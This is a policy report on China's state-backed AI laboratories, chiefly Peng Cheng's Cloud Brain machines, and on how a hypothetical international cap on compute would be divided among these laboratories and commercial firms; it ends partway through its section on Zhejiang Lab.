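# China's state-backed AI laboratories and their claim on computing power under a national cap

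## What the four laboratories are and what a cap would divide

China's state-backed AI laboratories are research bodies that a central, provincial or city government founded and mainly funds. The four best known are Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory. China also has commercial laboratories, which are companies that develop AI models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. Both groups need compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models.

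If an international agreement limited how much AI compute China could hold or use, the Chinese government would have to decide how to divide it. No such agreement existed in December 2026. Whether the government would put its own laboratories ahead of companies, and how that would affect progress on the most capable models, depends first on what these laboratories are and what a cap would limit.

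### Why the laboratories are regional

| Laboratory | Founded | City | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | September 2017 | Hangzhou | Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University, Alibaba |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2018 | Shenzhen | Guangdong provincial government, Shenzhen city government |
| BAAI | November 2018 | Beijing | Ministry of Science and Technology, Beijing city government |
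| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai | Established with the support of the Shanghai city government |

China's rich cities and provinces built several AI laboratories instead of a single national one, partly because of how Chinese policy normally works. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017 that called for local clusters of AI companies and research. Such plans give a general direction and leave the concrete steps to ministries and local governments, as DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) explains. In November 2018 the science ministry and the Beijing city government responded with a local action plan and founded BAAI along with it.

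The national route also had a poor record. The science ministry approved more than 15 new national laboratories in 2006, but only one of them, for marine science in Qingdao, existed by 2021 (Weinstein, Lee and colleagues, *China's State Key Laboratory System*, 2022). Zhejiang province, though, ordered its laboratory to be set up in 2017 and opened it on 6 September that year (China Daily, *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab*, 2017).

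The province still wanted national status for the laboratory. In its founding order, *浙江省人民政府关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017), the Zhejiang Provincial Government told the laboratory to compete to become the national laboratory for network information. Yuan Jixin, a deputy director, repeated the aim at the laboratory's first campus recruitment session, according to Wang, Wu and Ke's *底气十足的之江实验室首场校招不设人数上限* (2017). In effect, the province was funding a candidate and hoping that the central government would later adopt it. Zhejiang then announced four more provincial laboratories and gave Alibaba's research arm the main role in developing one of them, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou to build four major labs*.

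The Diplomat's *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China*, published in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, gives another reason for the laboratories. It argues that Chinese technology companies chased short-term profit and left major advances to the state, so the state set up its own laboratories and had wealthy city governments pay for them. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since produced China's best-known models, which is hard to reconcile with an industry that only commercialises what the state invents. The article also places the turn to direct state research in 2020, by which time three of the four laboratories already existed. It also raises the question of whether the central government would eventually merge the regional laboratories into one national system. A cap would make that question urgent, because without a merger the government would have to satisfy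 several provincial patrons from a single national allowance.

### The new-type R&D institution

Official or expert descriptions class all four laboratories as new-type R&D institutions (新型研发机构). The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) defines such an institution as an independent legal entity that mainly does research, technological innovation and R&D services. It has more than one kind of investor, and it hires and pays on market terms. It can register as a private non-profit, a public institution (the usual form for Chinese universities and hospitals) or an enterprise.

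The category is meant to let institutions keep state money while dropping much of the state's personnel system. A board that includes the funders, outside experts and representatives of the institution chooses the head and approves the budget and salaries. The institution picks its own research topics, recruits openly, and can give researchers equity or a share of the income from what they invent. Local governments may pay for buildings, equipment, staff housing and running costs, and the institution can also apply for national research programmes. It must have a Communist Party organisation. The ministry also limits all these freedoms with the principle that whoever establishes an institution can dissolve it.

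Beijing had ten new-type R&D institutions by May 2026, in fields from quantum technology to brain science, and gave them long-term funding and more say over how to spend it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). IGCC and MERICS's *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes* (2024) describes how Guangdong has used the same type of institution as a regional tool for moving technology into industry.

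Formal national laboratories (国家实验室) are a separate category at the top of the state research system. Weinstein and colleagues counted only 20 in 2022, seven of which carried the newer title of national research centre. Peng Cheng is harder to classify. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the laboratory both as a participant in the national laboratory system and as a new-type R&D institution that Guangdong and Shenzhen set up.

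University institutes differ from new-type institutions mainly in independence and size. A university institute answers to its university, while a new-type institution has its own board and legal personality. Most of China's state key laboratories, a large tier below the national ones, grew out of existing research groups at universities, companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Weinstein and colleagues found staff numbers for some of the government-run ones, which had 66 full-time employees on average. When Zhejiang Lab opened, it planned to recruit 2,000 people by 2022.

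Unlike a state-backed laboratory, a state-owned company exists to sell things. A commercial laboratory also sells things, and its owners can take the profit. New-type institutions that register as non-profits are not allowed to pay dividends to their funders, and the ministry encourages even those that register as enterprises to put profits back into research. State-backed and commercial laboratories both pay market salaries, but they differ in who founded them and where any surplus goes.

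BAAI is hard to classify. In March 2025 the United States added it to the Entity List, which names organisations to which suppliers may export controlled American technology only with a licence. BAAI objected that it was a private non-profit research institution, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025), and it describes itself to users of its models in nearly the same words. This description suggests a charity independent of the government. A translator's note to the ministry's 2019 document also explains the Chinese legal form as a non-profit that private people or social organisations run without government funding.

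According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city's science commission and Haidian District launched the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018) describes the academy as directed and supported by the city and district governments. The science minister and the mayor of Beijing witnessed its founding. In a 2021 South China Morning Post article about a BAAI language model, Feng called the academy government-funded and non-profit.

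These descriptions are compatible. The ministry lets a new-type institution register as a private non-profit and still have a local government pay its bills, so its "private" registration is little guide to its funding. Huang, the first dean, said the academy worked under the rules Beijing issued in 2018 to support new-type R&D institutions, Huanqiu reported. Companies including Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi also back BAAI. None of these accounts gives the city's share of the budget, so calling BAAI "mainly" state-funded is a reasonable inference from how it was set up.

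Under a cap, BAAI's classification would matter. A rule that allocated compute by registered legal form could group it with private bodies, while a rule based on founders would group it with Peng Cheng. Zhejiang Lab raises a different problem. It is a public institution in mixed ownership, and one of its three founders, Alibaba, would be a rival claimant for compute.

### How to count compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A PFLOPS is instead a speed, one quadrillion (10^15) such operations per second (Fan, 2025). A thousand PFLOPS make one EFLOPS. Chinese reports often shorten PFLOPS to "P", so a "1,000P" computing centre has a capacity of one EFLOPS.

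The two units connect through time:

total FLOP = rated speed × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of running

A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each rated at 0.3 PFLOPS, has a combined rating of 3,000 PFLOPS. If it achieves 40% of that in practice and trains one model for 90 days, it performs about 9 × 10^24 operations. The numbers are illustrative, but the scale is realistic. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), from a Chinese government research academy for telecommunications, states that training a large foundation model from scratch requires an EFLOPS-class cluster of ten thousand chips. Centres with hundreds of PFLOPS are enough to train models of around ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, or to run finished models.

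A chip's rated speed means little without knowing the precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 is a 32-bit format for decimal numbers and keeps about seven significant digits. FP16 has half the bits and keeps about three. FP8 has eight bits and is coarser still. INT8 also has eight bits but holds only whole numbers, with 256 possible values, so an INT8 operation is not, strictly speaking, a FLOP. Shorter numbers take less memory and simpler circuits, and a chip can process more of them per second. Many AI chips that support 8-bit formats are rated twice as fast at them as at FP16.

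Suppose two computing centres own identical sets of such chips. One advertises 1,000 PFLOPS, measured at FP16, and the other advertises 2,000, measured at INT8. Adding the two figures gives 3,000, but that is not their combined capacity in either format. Together they have 2,000 at FP16, or 4,000 at INT8.

Official figures for China's computing power are also hard to compare across years. The National Data Administration, which oversees China's data infrastructure, put the total at 280 EFLOPS at FP32 in its *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025). The following year's edition put "intelligent" computing power, the part built for AI, at 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) at FP16, according to Gao's report for the Xinhua news agency, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). The second figure is nearly six times the first, but this ratio does not measure growth because the second figure covers only AI computing and uses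 a lower precision. Halving the FP16 figure would not correct for the change in precision, since many AI chips are rated at much more than twice their FP32 speed when running at FP16.

### The national stock

The best available figure for the computing power a cap would limit is the 1.59 million PFLOPS counted for the end of 2025. The agency ranked this total second in the world. The same count included 42 clusters of at least ten thousand chips. A cluster of ten thousand of the illustrative chips above would hold less than 0.2% of the national total.

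The stock is growing fast, but the rate is unclear. In September 2025 Fan reported a national figure of about 780,000 PFLOPS. The later figure is twice as large, but some of the difference may not be new hardware, because the two counts may have used different precisions or covered different machines.

Rated capacity also does not show how much useful work a centre does. CAICT found that use varies widely between AI computing centres, and singled out those built under the lead of local governments or state-owned platforms as still falling short on benefits. If a cap counted machines, an idle centre would use up as much of China's allowance as a busy one of equal size.

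The central government also does not direct most of this capacity day to day. A national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can schedule 110,000 PFLOPS of their capacity for the economy, major research and public services, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If that figure is also measured at FP16, it is about 7% of the total. To divide up the rest, the government would have to instruct the owners, and neither Gao nor CCPIT breaks the total down by owner.

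### What a cap could limit

No international cap on China's AI compute is in force. The Entity List, an American export restriction, makes it harder for BAAI and Peng Cheng, both listed, to buy controlled American technology, but it does not limit how much compute China as a whole may own or build. A cap would set that limit, and negotiators could apply it to any of three quantities.

They could limit the total number of chips that China holds. Because chips differ so much in speed, the text would probably have to set the limit in a common measure such as PFLOPS at FP16. The choice of precision would then be open to bargaining, since it would determine how much each type of chip counted. As an arbitrary example, a ceiling at half the end-of-2025 stock would be 795,000 PFLOPS. All the chips in the country would have to fit under it, from those in Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain machines to those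 in the data centres that serve Alibaba's customers.

A cap could instead limit the size of any one cluster, meaning the number of chips that fast links join into a single machine. China could then own any number of chips if it kept them in small enough clusters. Inspectors would have to check how the chips are connected as well as count them.

Or they could limit the total FLOP of a single training run. The run in the example above, at about 9 × 10^24 operations, would count the same whether it took 90 days on the full cluster or 180 days on half of it. This kind of limit applies to the model, not the hardware, so verifying it means checking what the machines did and for how long.

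Only a ceiling on total holdings directly gives China a fixed quantity of computing power to divide. The other two limit each project separately, although someone would still have to choose who runs the largest clusters or training runs allowed. Under a binding ceiling on the total, a PFLOPS that goes to a state laboratory is unavailable to companies unless they share the machine. An international agreement could set the allowance and leave its division to China. The government would then have to choose whether Peng Cheng, Zhejiang Lab, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory received compute before DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and Chinese progress at the frontier would depend partly on that choice.

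## Peng Cheng Laboratory and its Cloud Brain machines

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has the largest publicly documented compute of the four state-backed laboratories, in a series of three machines called Cloud Brain (鹏城云脑). The laboratory would probably have the most at stake if a cap forced China to divide a limited allowance of compute.

The laboratory does more than train its own models. MERICS describes it as pooling talent, money and equipment, and building large-scale computing infrastructure for AI research. In *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (2020), a set of slides that also includes some results from 2021, the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, said the aim was to supply the AI community with computing power, data and models. The state-owned operator China Telecom, which has a joint research unit with the laboratory, calls it an important part of China's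 "national strategic science and technology force" (国家战略科技力量) in *中国电信天翼云携手鹏城实验室成立算力网实验室助推科技强国建设* (2025). This is an official label for the institutions that the leadership relies on for priority research.

| Machine | Chips | Rated speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain I | Nvidia | 120 PFLOPS | Developed in 2019 |
| Cloud Brain II | 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 | About 1,000 PFLOPS | First phase launched in 2019, full version released in 2020 |
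| Cloud Brain III | Huawei Ascend 910C | 16,000 PFLOPS planned | 10,000 PFLOPS reportedly in trial operation in October 2026 |

### From Nvidia to Huawei

Gao Wen gave the 120 PFLOPS figure for Cloud Brain I, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. The laboratory began switching to Chinese chips within the same year. On 29 November 2019, it launched the first phase of Cloud Brain II with Huawei (Global Times' *Huawei and PCL jointly push AI one step further*, 2019). The new machine used Ascend, Huawei's family of AI chips and the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Cloud Brain had 100 PFLOPS at the launch, with 1,000 planned for the next year, according to SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. By September 2020, the machine had a 3,011-square-metre site in a Shenzhen industrial park and was about to start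 computing tests (Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test*, 2020).

Gao Wen's slides have enough detail to check the headline speed. Cloud Brain II has 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, and each has a rating of 0.256 PFLOPS at FP16:

4,096 × 0.256 ≈ 1,049 PFLOPS

Cloud Brain II's 1,000 PFLOPS is an FP16 figure, so it can be compared directly with the national total for AI computing. At INT8 the same machine would be rated at about 2,100 petaops.

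The machine has 512 nodes, or servers, with eight AI chips in each. Its designers replaced the two ordinary x86 processors in each node with four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors, to keep the AI chips better supplied with work. They also raised the data links from two lines of 25 gigabits per second to two of 100, and removed a bottleneck that had halved the bandwidth between parts of the network. A large model is too big for one chip, so engineers split it across many, and if the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting for each other's results.

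Some evidence suggests that the design worked. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how quickly a system trains standard models. In the results on Gao Wen's slides, 1,024 of the Ascend chips trained the image-recognition model ResNet-50 in 0.65 minutes, and the same number of Nvidia A100 chips took 0.58. The Ascend group had a lower rated speed, 256 PFLOPS against 312, so it did slightly more training per rated PFLOPS. But ResNet-50 is tiny compared with a modern language model, so this result is weak evidence of how the machine would perform on one.

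The laboratory trained its own models, including the PanGu language model, on Cloud Brain II, but outsiders also used its machines. MERICS found that Cloud Brain had helped Huawei and Baidu train language models, and that the laboratory was using it to run DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. More than 80 PFLOPS of Cloud Brain II, about 8% of the machine, went to a national software competition with over 5,000 entrants. In 2023 the laboratory opened a research platform for astronomy and remote sensing on the same hardware (Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PengCheng unveiled Nebula System to support international big science projects*, 2023). Under a cap, then, companies could still use some of the computing power that the government gave to Peng Cheng.

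### Cloud Brain III is late and unfinished

In November 2023 Gao Wen announced that Cloud Brain III would use Huawei's new Ascend 910C chip and reach up to 16,000 PFLOPS, about fifteen times the speed of Cloud Brain II. Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reported that it would "probably" be the largest AI computing platform in the world. The laboratory expected to launch it around late 2024 to early 2025, according to China Economic Review, which cited the same Caixin reporting.

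That date passed. In June 2026 Cloud Brain III took first place on the IO500, a world ranking of storage systems for large computers, with a score of 603,334 (科技日报's *603334分，斩获双料第一*, 2026). The result shows that the storage was working but not how many AI chips were, because the test measures how fast a machine reads and writes data.

The next milestone came in October 2026, around the time of a computing conference in Shenzhen. *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), an article on the infrastructure and property news site 睿思网, reported that 10,000 PFLOPS had gone into trial operation and that the project had entered a phase of "building while operating". The article quotes no official, and no first-hand announcement from the laboratory has turned up. The number is still plausible, given the storage result four months earlier. If it is right, Cloud Brain III had reached 62.5% of its planned speed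 roughly a year and a half to two years after its planned debut. A shortage of 910C chips is one possible cause of the delay, though none of these accounts gives a reason.

The number of chips in Cloud Brain III can be estimated from Huawei's "supernodes", groups of 910C chips sold together with very fast links between them. One of these, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, is rated at 300 PFLOPS, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou, says its own 910C supernode links 384 chips (*Trial Operation of the HPC Domestic Cluster (Phase IV)*). If the two supernodes have the same configuration, each chip supplies about 0.78 PFLOPS. Cloud Brain III would then need about 20,500 chips when complete, and the part in trial operation would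 have about 12,800.

That is a lot of chips for a research laboratory, but few by Huawei's standards. The finished Cloud Brain III would equal about 53 of Huawei's 910C supernodes. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these by September 2026. By then Huawei was already presenting a supernode with the newer Ascend 960, so the laboratory will complete its largest machine with an older generation of chip.

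In June 2026 another Shenzhen team ran 910C chips at more than 30% of their rated speed while further training an existing DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型*, 2026). At 30% of rated speed, the 10,000 PFLOPS in trial operation would perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in a 90-day training run, compared with about 3.7 × 10^25 for the full machine and 2.4 × 10^24 for Cloud Brain II.

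The "world's largest" prediction did not hold for long. Beijing's public AI computing platform passed 10,000 PFLOPS in March 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025), more than a year before Cloud Brain III reportedly reached that level. In 2026 the Chinese computer maker Sugon exhibited a system that can link over 100,000 Chinese AI chips (Wang and Ma, *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, 2026). The Shenzhen government now makes the narrower prediction that the finished Cloud Brain III will be the largest single machine among China's major science facilities that can support research on trillion-parameter models, according to Yicai's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026). This may well be true, since few commercial clusters would count as science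 facilities.

### What its place on the national facility list means

Cloud Brain III is on the central government's list of major science and technology infrastructure for the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021 to 2025). Yicai, citing the Shenzhen government, reports that it is the only facility in the city on that list. The label, 国家重大科技基础设施, covers large research installations such as telescopes and particle accelerators. In his slides, Gao Wen links the Cloud Brain project to the version of the list belonging to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning ministry.

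Cloud Brain III has national approval, although Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen founded the laboratory. Peng Cheng leads the construction. Neither the laboratory nor the governments behind it appear to have published a budget for the machine or for the laboratory as a whole, and no official source gives the split between central and local money. As founders, Guangdong and Shenzhen probably pay part of the cost, but this is a guess.

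It is also unclear who decides how the machine is used. According to 睿思网, it is meant for training Chinese large models and supporting AI for Science, the use of AI models for research in fields such as chemistry and earth science. 睿思网 also describes it as a future core node of the China Computing Net, a planned network of computing centres. Neither description establishes who gets time on the machine or who decides when users' requests conflict. The laboratory allocated time on Cloud Brain II for competitions and outside research, which suggests that it handles daily allocation itself. There is no public information on whether the NDRC could overrule it.

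No Chinese official has discussed how the list would count under an international cap. Peng Cheng could at least cite it in its favour, because the planning ministry has already accepted the project as a national one, a status no company's data centre gets merely by being large. The argument is weaker for the unfinished part of the project, because it is easier to stop a laboratory from installing chips than to take away chips that researchers already use. The plan period ended in 2025, and if the October report is right, 6,000 PFLOPS had yet to enter service.

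### About 1% of the national stock

Set against the Xinhua count of the national stock, Cloud Brain III looks small:

16,000 ÷ 1,590,000 ≈ 1.0%

The 10,000 PFLOPS in trial operation make up 0.6% of the country's compute, and Cloud Brain II makes up less than 0.1%. Even the best-equipped state laboratory therefore has only a small share, and the government could meet its needs in full without taking much from anyone else. Under the example cap of half the 2025 stock, the finished machine would use 2% of the compute allowed.

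The percentage compares a machine that was still incomplete in October 2026 with a total from December 2025. That total keeps growing, so the machine's share will probably be lower when it is completed. The reports on Cloud Brain III also do not state the numerical precision of its rating. The chip estimate above matches Huawei's usual figure for the hardware, but that figure has no stated precision either. If the 16,000 rating is for 8-bit arithmetic, the share at FP16 would be about half as large.

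More importantly, a share of the total does not show how much of the compute is in one place. A thousand separate centres with 16 PFLOPS each would also add up to 16,000 PFLOPS, but nobody could use them together to train a large model efficiently. With about 20,500 chips, the finished Cloud Brain III would join the fairly small group of Chinese clusters with more than 10,000 chips. If an agreement limited the size of single clusters instead of the national total, Cloud Brain III could be among the first Chinese machines to reach the limit.

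The computing cluster that Shenzhen switched on in March 2026 is probably separate from Cloud Brain III, although both are in the same city, use Ascend 910C chips and are roughly the same size. The new cluster has 11,000 PFLOPS and brought a complex with an earlier phase of 3,000 up to 14,000 (Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster*, 2026). Global Times does not mention the laboratory and describes the cluster's operation as market-oriented. The cluster also started up about seven months before the reported trial operation of Cloud Brain III. The June training run on a DeepSeek model does not connect the two facilities, because it used a computing platform called 深智城, and the partners that 金融界 names include Huawei and several Shenzhen institutes but not Peng Cheng. Adding the 11,000 PFLOPS to the laboratory's planned machine would inflate the laboratory's share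 of the national stock from 1.0% to 1.7%.

It is easy to make the same mistake with LineShine, another Shenzhen machine. It stands in the same science park as Cloud Brain III, and People's Daily Online's *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研* (2026) presents the two as a pair of "super brains". In June 2026 LineShine became the world's fastest supercomputer at 2.198 EFLOPS, according to South's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026). That speed was measured in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more demanding than the short formats AI chips mainly use, so it cannot be added to, or ranked against, the rated speed of a Cloud Brain machine.

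### The 2026 award and the Huawei partnership

The laboratory's influence on Chinese computing is much larger than 1%, if the claims around its latest prize hold. On 8 July 2026 Cloud Brain II won a first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award. Peng Cheng was the lead institution, with Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University among its partners. The *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily* sets out the project's results in *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026):

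- The project guided the construction of 25 AI computing centres, in Beijing, Wuhan and other cities.
- Companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile followed it with more than ten Ascend clusters of ten thousand chips each.
- Total shipments of the related Chinese chips passed one million.
- More than half of China's home-grown large models drew on the project for training or deployment.

A local newspaper reporting on a local winner is not a neutral source for these large numbers. It does not explain what "guided" means for a given centre, or what support a model had to receive to count. The million chips also reflect Huawei's sales more than the laboratory's achievement, since American export controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to order Ascend chips whether or not Cloud Brain II existed. Still, somebody had to show that thousands of these chips could work as one machine, and Cloud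 Brain II did that early.

If all million chips were data-centre models between the Ascend 910 and the 910C, they would supply roughly 256,000 to 780,000 PFLOPS, or 16% to 49% of the end-2025 stock. The true figure could easily be lower, since some shipments may be smaller chips and some may no longer be in use. Even so, the hardware line that the laboratory helped to prove probably supplies many times more computing power than anything the laboratory owns. Under a cap, those chips would count against their owners' allowances, and the laboratory would have no claim on them.

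The award supports arguments both for and against giving a state laboratory priority for compute. It suggests that compute there can benefit the whole industry, but also that the laboratory did not need much of it, because the machine that won the prize accounts for less than 0.1% of the national stock. The second conclusion seems to me too strong as a general rule, since a test machine has to grow along with the clusters it is meant to prepare for, but it does weaken any argument that influence requires a large share.

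Huawei has been part of the project throughout. It supplied the Ascend chips, Kunpeng processors and Atlas 900 cluster design for Cloud Brain II, and the two organisations formed a joint research team around MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training AI models (MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team*). The software matters as much as the chips because most AI developers learned on Nvidia's tools, and a model written for those tools needs reworking before it runs well on Ascend. In the first half of 2021 the laboratory's open-source community held a series of sessions where developers reworked models on Cloud Brain II. They contributed more than 70 models, over 60% of the converted models in MindSpore's public collection, according to Gao Wen's slides.

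The laboratory thus buys from Huawei, tests its products and recruits developers for its software. Compute that the government reserved for Peng Cheng would serve the state but also indirectly help Huawei, a very large company. DeepSeek or Moonshot could reasonably object that Huawei was getting public help that they were not.

### Defence ties and the Entity List

The United States added Peng Cheng Laboratory to the Entity List on 6 January 2025. Officials review licence applications for exports to it with a presumption of denial. In *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs the list, gives a single set of grounds for seven Chinese organisations, including the laboratory. It accuses them of acquiring or trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and links them to "activities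 of concern", including hypersonic weapons development, software models of weapons damage, and support for military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users.

The grounds cover all seven organisations jointly, so they do not establish what Peng Cheng itself did. Several of the other six are optics institutes or instrument makers, and the hypersonics charge may concern them more than a computing laboratory. The legal standard is also fairly low, since the government needs only reasonable cause to believe that an organisation is involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The bureau published no evidence specific to the laboratory and did not mention Cloud Brain.

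According to MERICS, the laboratory hosts one of China's most advanced cyber ranges, a simulated network on which people practise attack and defence. Analysts believe the Chinese military uses it to rehearse offensive operations. Fang Binxing, who created the range and is best known as the father of China's internet censorship system, has called for using AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable and harder to detect. MERICS also counts around 410 scientists at the laboratory in fields it considers likely to aid military-civil fusion. The laboratory's research partners include the National University of Defense Technology, according to IMR Media's *Peng Cheng Laboratory Cyber Range*.

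This is good evidence that the laboratory has military connections, but it only suggests military use. MERICS presents the range's offensive purpose as a hypothesis. Its count of scientists is based on broad research fields, many of which have civilian uses. The laboratory's researchers also co-wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022.

The listing probably did little to slow the Cloud Brain machines, since the laboratory had chosen Huawei chips more than five years earlier. It could matter more under an agreement capping total holdings, which would need some way to check how many chips each large site has. China might be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory that also hosts a cyber range with suspected military users, but the other parties would have reason to insist on access.

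## Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Peng Cheng's claim on compute would start from machines it already runs. The other three state-backed laboratories have less documented hardware, so their claims would depend more on the work they do. Shanghai AI Laboratory works mainly on science and safety, Zhejiang Lab has put AI computers on satellites, and BAAI leads the development of software that lets AI models run on many kinds of chip. Shanghai and Beijing also report very large computing totals, but these cover whole cities and are a poor guide to what their laboratories can use.

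### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory concentrates on AI for Science. In February 2026 it released a trillion-parameter science model that anyone can download, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). It plans to keep releasing its work openly and to let companies use its models commercially for free. It also wants the model to work with Chinese computing technology end to end, which would make its research less dependent on American chips. The city's announcement does not name the chips used to train the model.

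The announcement also does not give the laboratory's budget or say how much of it the city pays.

At the end of March 2026, the laboratory and its partners launched a platform whose name *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (GMT8 Press, 2026) translates as "Super Intelligence Fusion Computing Platform". The Chinese original is probably 超智融合, a computing term that joins the words for supercomputing (超算) and AI computing (智算), so the platform probably has nothing to do with superintelligence.

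Scientists often need both kinds of machine. A climate team, for example, might simulate the atmosphere on a supercomputer in 64-bit arithmetic, then train an AI model on the results using chips that work with 16 bits or fewer. A platform that schedules work across both could save the team from arranging time with two owners. At the same event, the laboratory released a scientific database that developers can use directly for AI training and announced joint projects on compute, data and scientific uses.

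GMT8 Press does not give the platform's capacity or name the partners. Both details matter because scheduling only assigns jobs to machines and adds no chips. If the partners own the machines, those machines would count against the partners' allowances under a cap on total holdings. The laboratory would then care less about its own allowance than about whether its partners kept lending their machines, and a partner facing a cut might well take its machines back for its own work.

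Shanghai as a whole had more than 120,000 PFLOPS of AI computing power in January 2026, as Zhu reported in *Shanghai's AI Computing Power Hits 120,000P* (2026). If that count uses the same precision as the national one, it is about 7.5% of the national stock at the end of 2025. It is also 7.5 times the planned speed of Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III, so attributing the city's total to Shanghai AI Laboratory would make the laboratory look far better equipped than Peng Cheng.

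Zhu does not mention the laboratory. The electronics group INESA leads the city's plans for new computing centres, and the other companies involved include Alibaba, Huawei and several Shanghai chip makers. The 120,000 PFLOPS is therefore a very loose upper limit on the laboratory's computing power in the city.

The laboratory's ties to national policy are clearest in standards and safety. In 2023 China's national AI standards group chose it to lead a working group on large models, together with companies including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba. These standards set out how developers should test and compare models. The central authorities therefore already use the laboratory to coordinate competing companies, although leading the group gives it no control over anyone's compute.

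Its safety work also extends to the national level. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the association mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. They describe it as a coalition of existing institutions, so the government doesn't have to choose one over the others.

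Some CnAISDA members, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT, test models, but the association itself does not, unlike the British and American institutes. Some tests check for text that the government considers harmful to China's image, while others check whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of these tests are sometimes unclear, as is the association's exact relationship with the government.

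Testing a finished model usually takes far less compute than training one, so safety work alone would justify a claim to only a small part of a capped allowance. Safety work could matter more in negotiating the cap, because an agreement would need Chinese experts whom foreign governments already know, and CnAISDA exists largely to put such people forward. This is an inference from what the association does now; Singer and colleagues do not discuss a compute cap.

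Shanghai AI Laboratory does not appear to be on the American Entity List. The United States did not include it when it added Peng Cheng on 6 January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), or among the 12 organisations in the rule that added BAAI that March. The laboratory still cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, because separate American rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China.

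### Zhejiang Lab

Zhejiang Lab began as the province's candidate for a national laboratory in network information. It has since turned to scientific computing and developed its own science model. Its best-known project is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of satellites that carry AI computers.

Zhejiang Lab's director is Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, Alibaba Cloud. A rule that put state laboratories first would therefore help a laboratory that Alibaba co-founded and its former cloud chief runs. DeepSeek or Moonshot might reasonably ask for a guarantee that none of the laboratory's allowance would reach Alibaba. Published accounts of the laboratory's satellite constellation do not name Alibaba as a user, so the concern is about how the laboratory is set up rather than anything it is known to have done.

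Those accounts also give no budget for the laboratory and no capacity figure for its computers on the ground. The only computing capacity they report is a very small amount in orbit.

### The Three-Body constellation

A Long March 2D rocket carried the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation into orbit on 14 May 2025. The name refers to Newton's three-body problem, in which three objects pull on one another in complicated ways. Wang said it stood for different organisations combining their strengths, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits* (2025).

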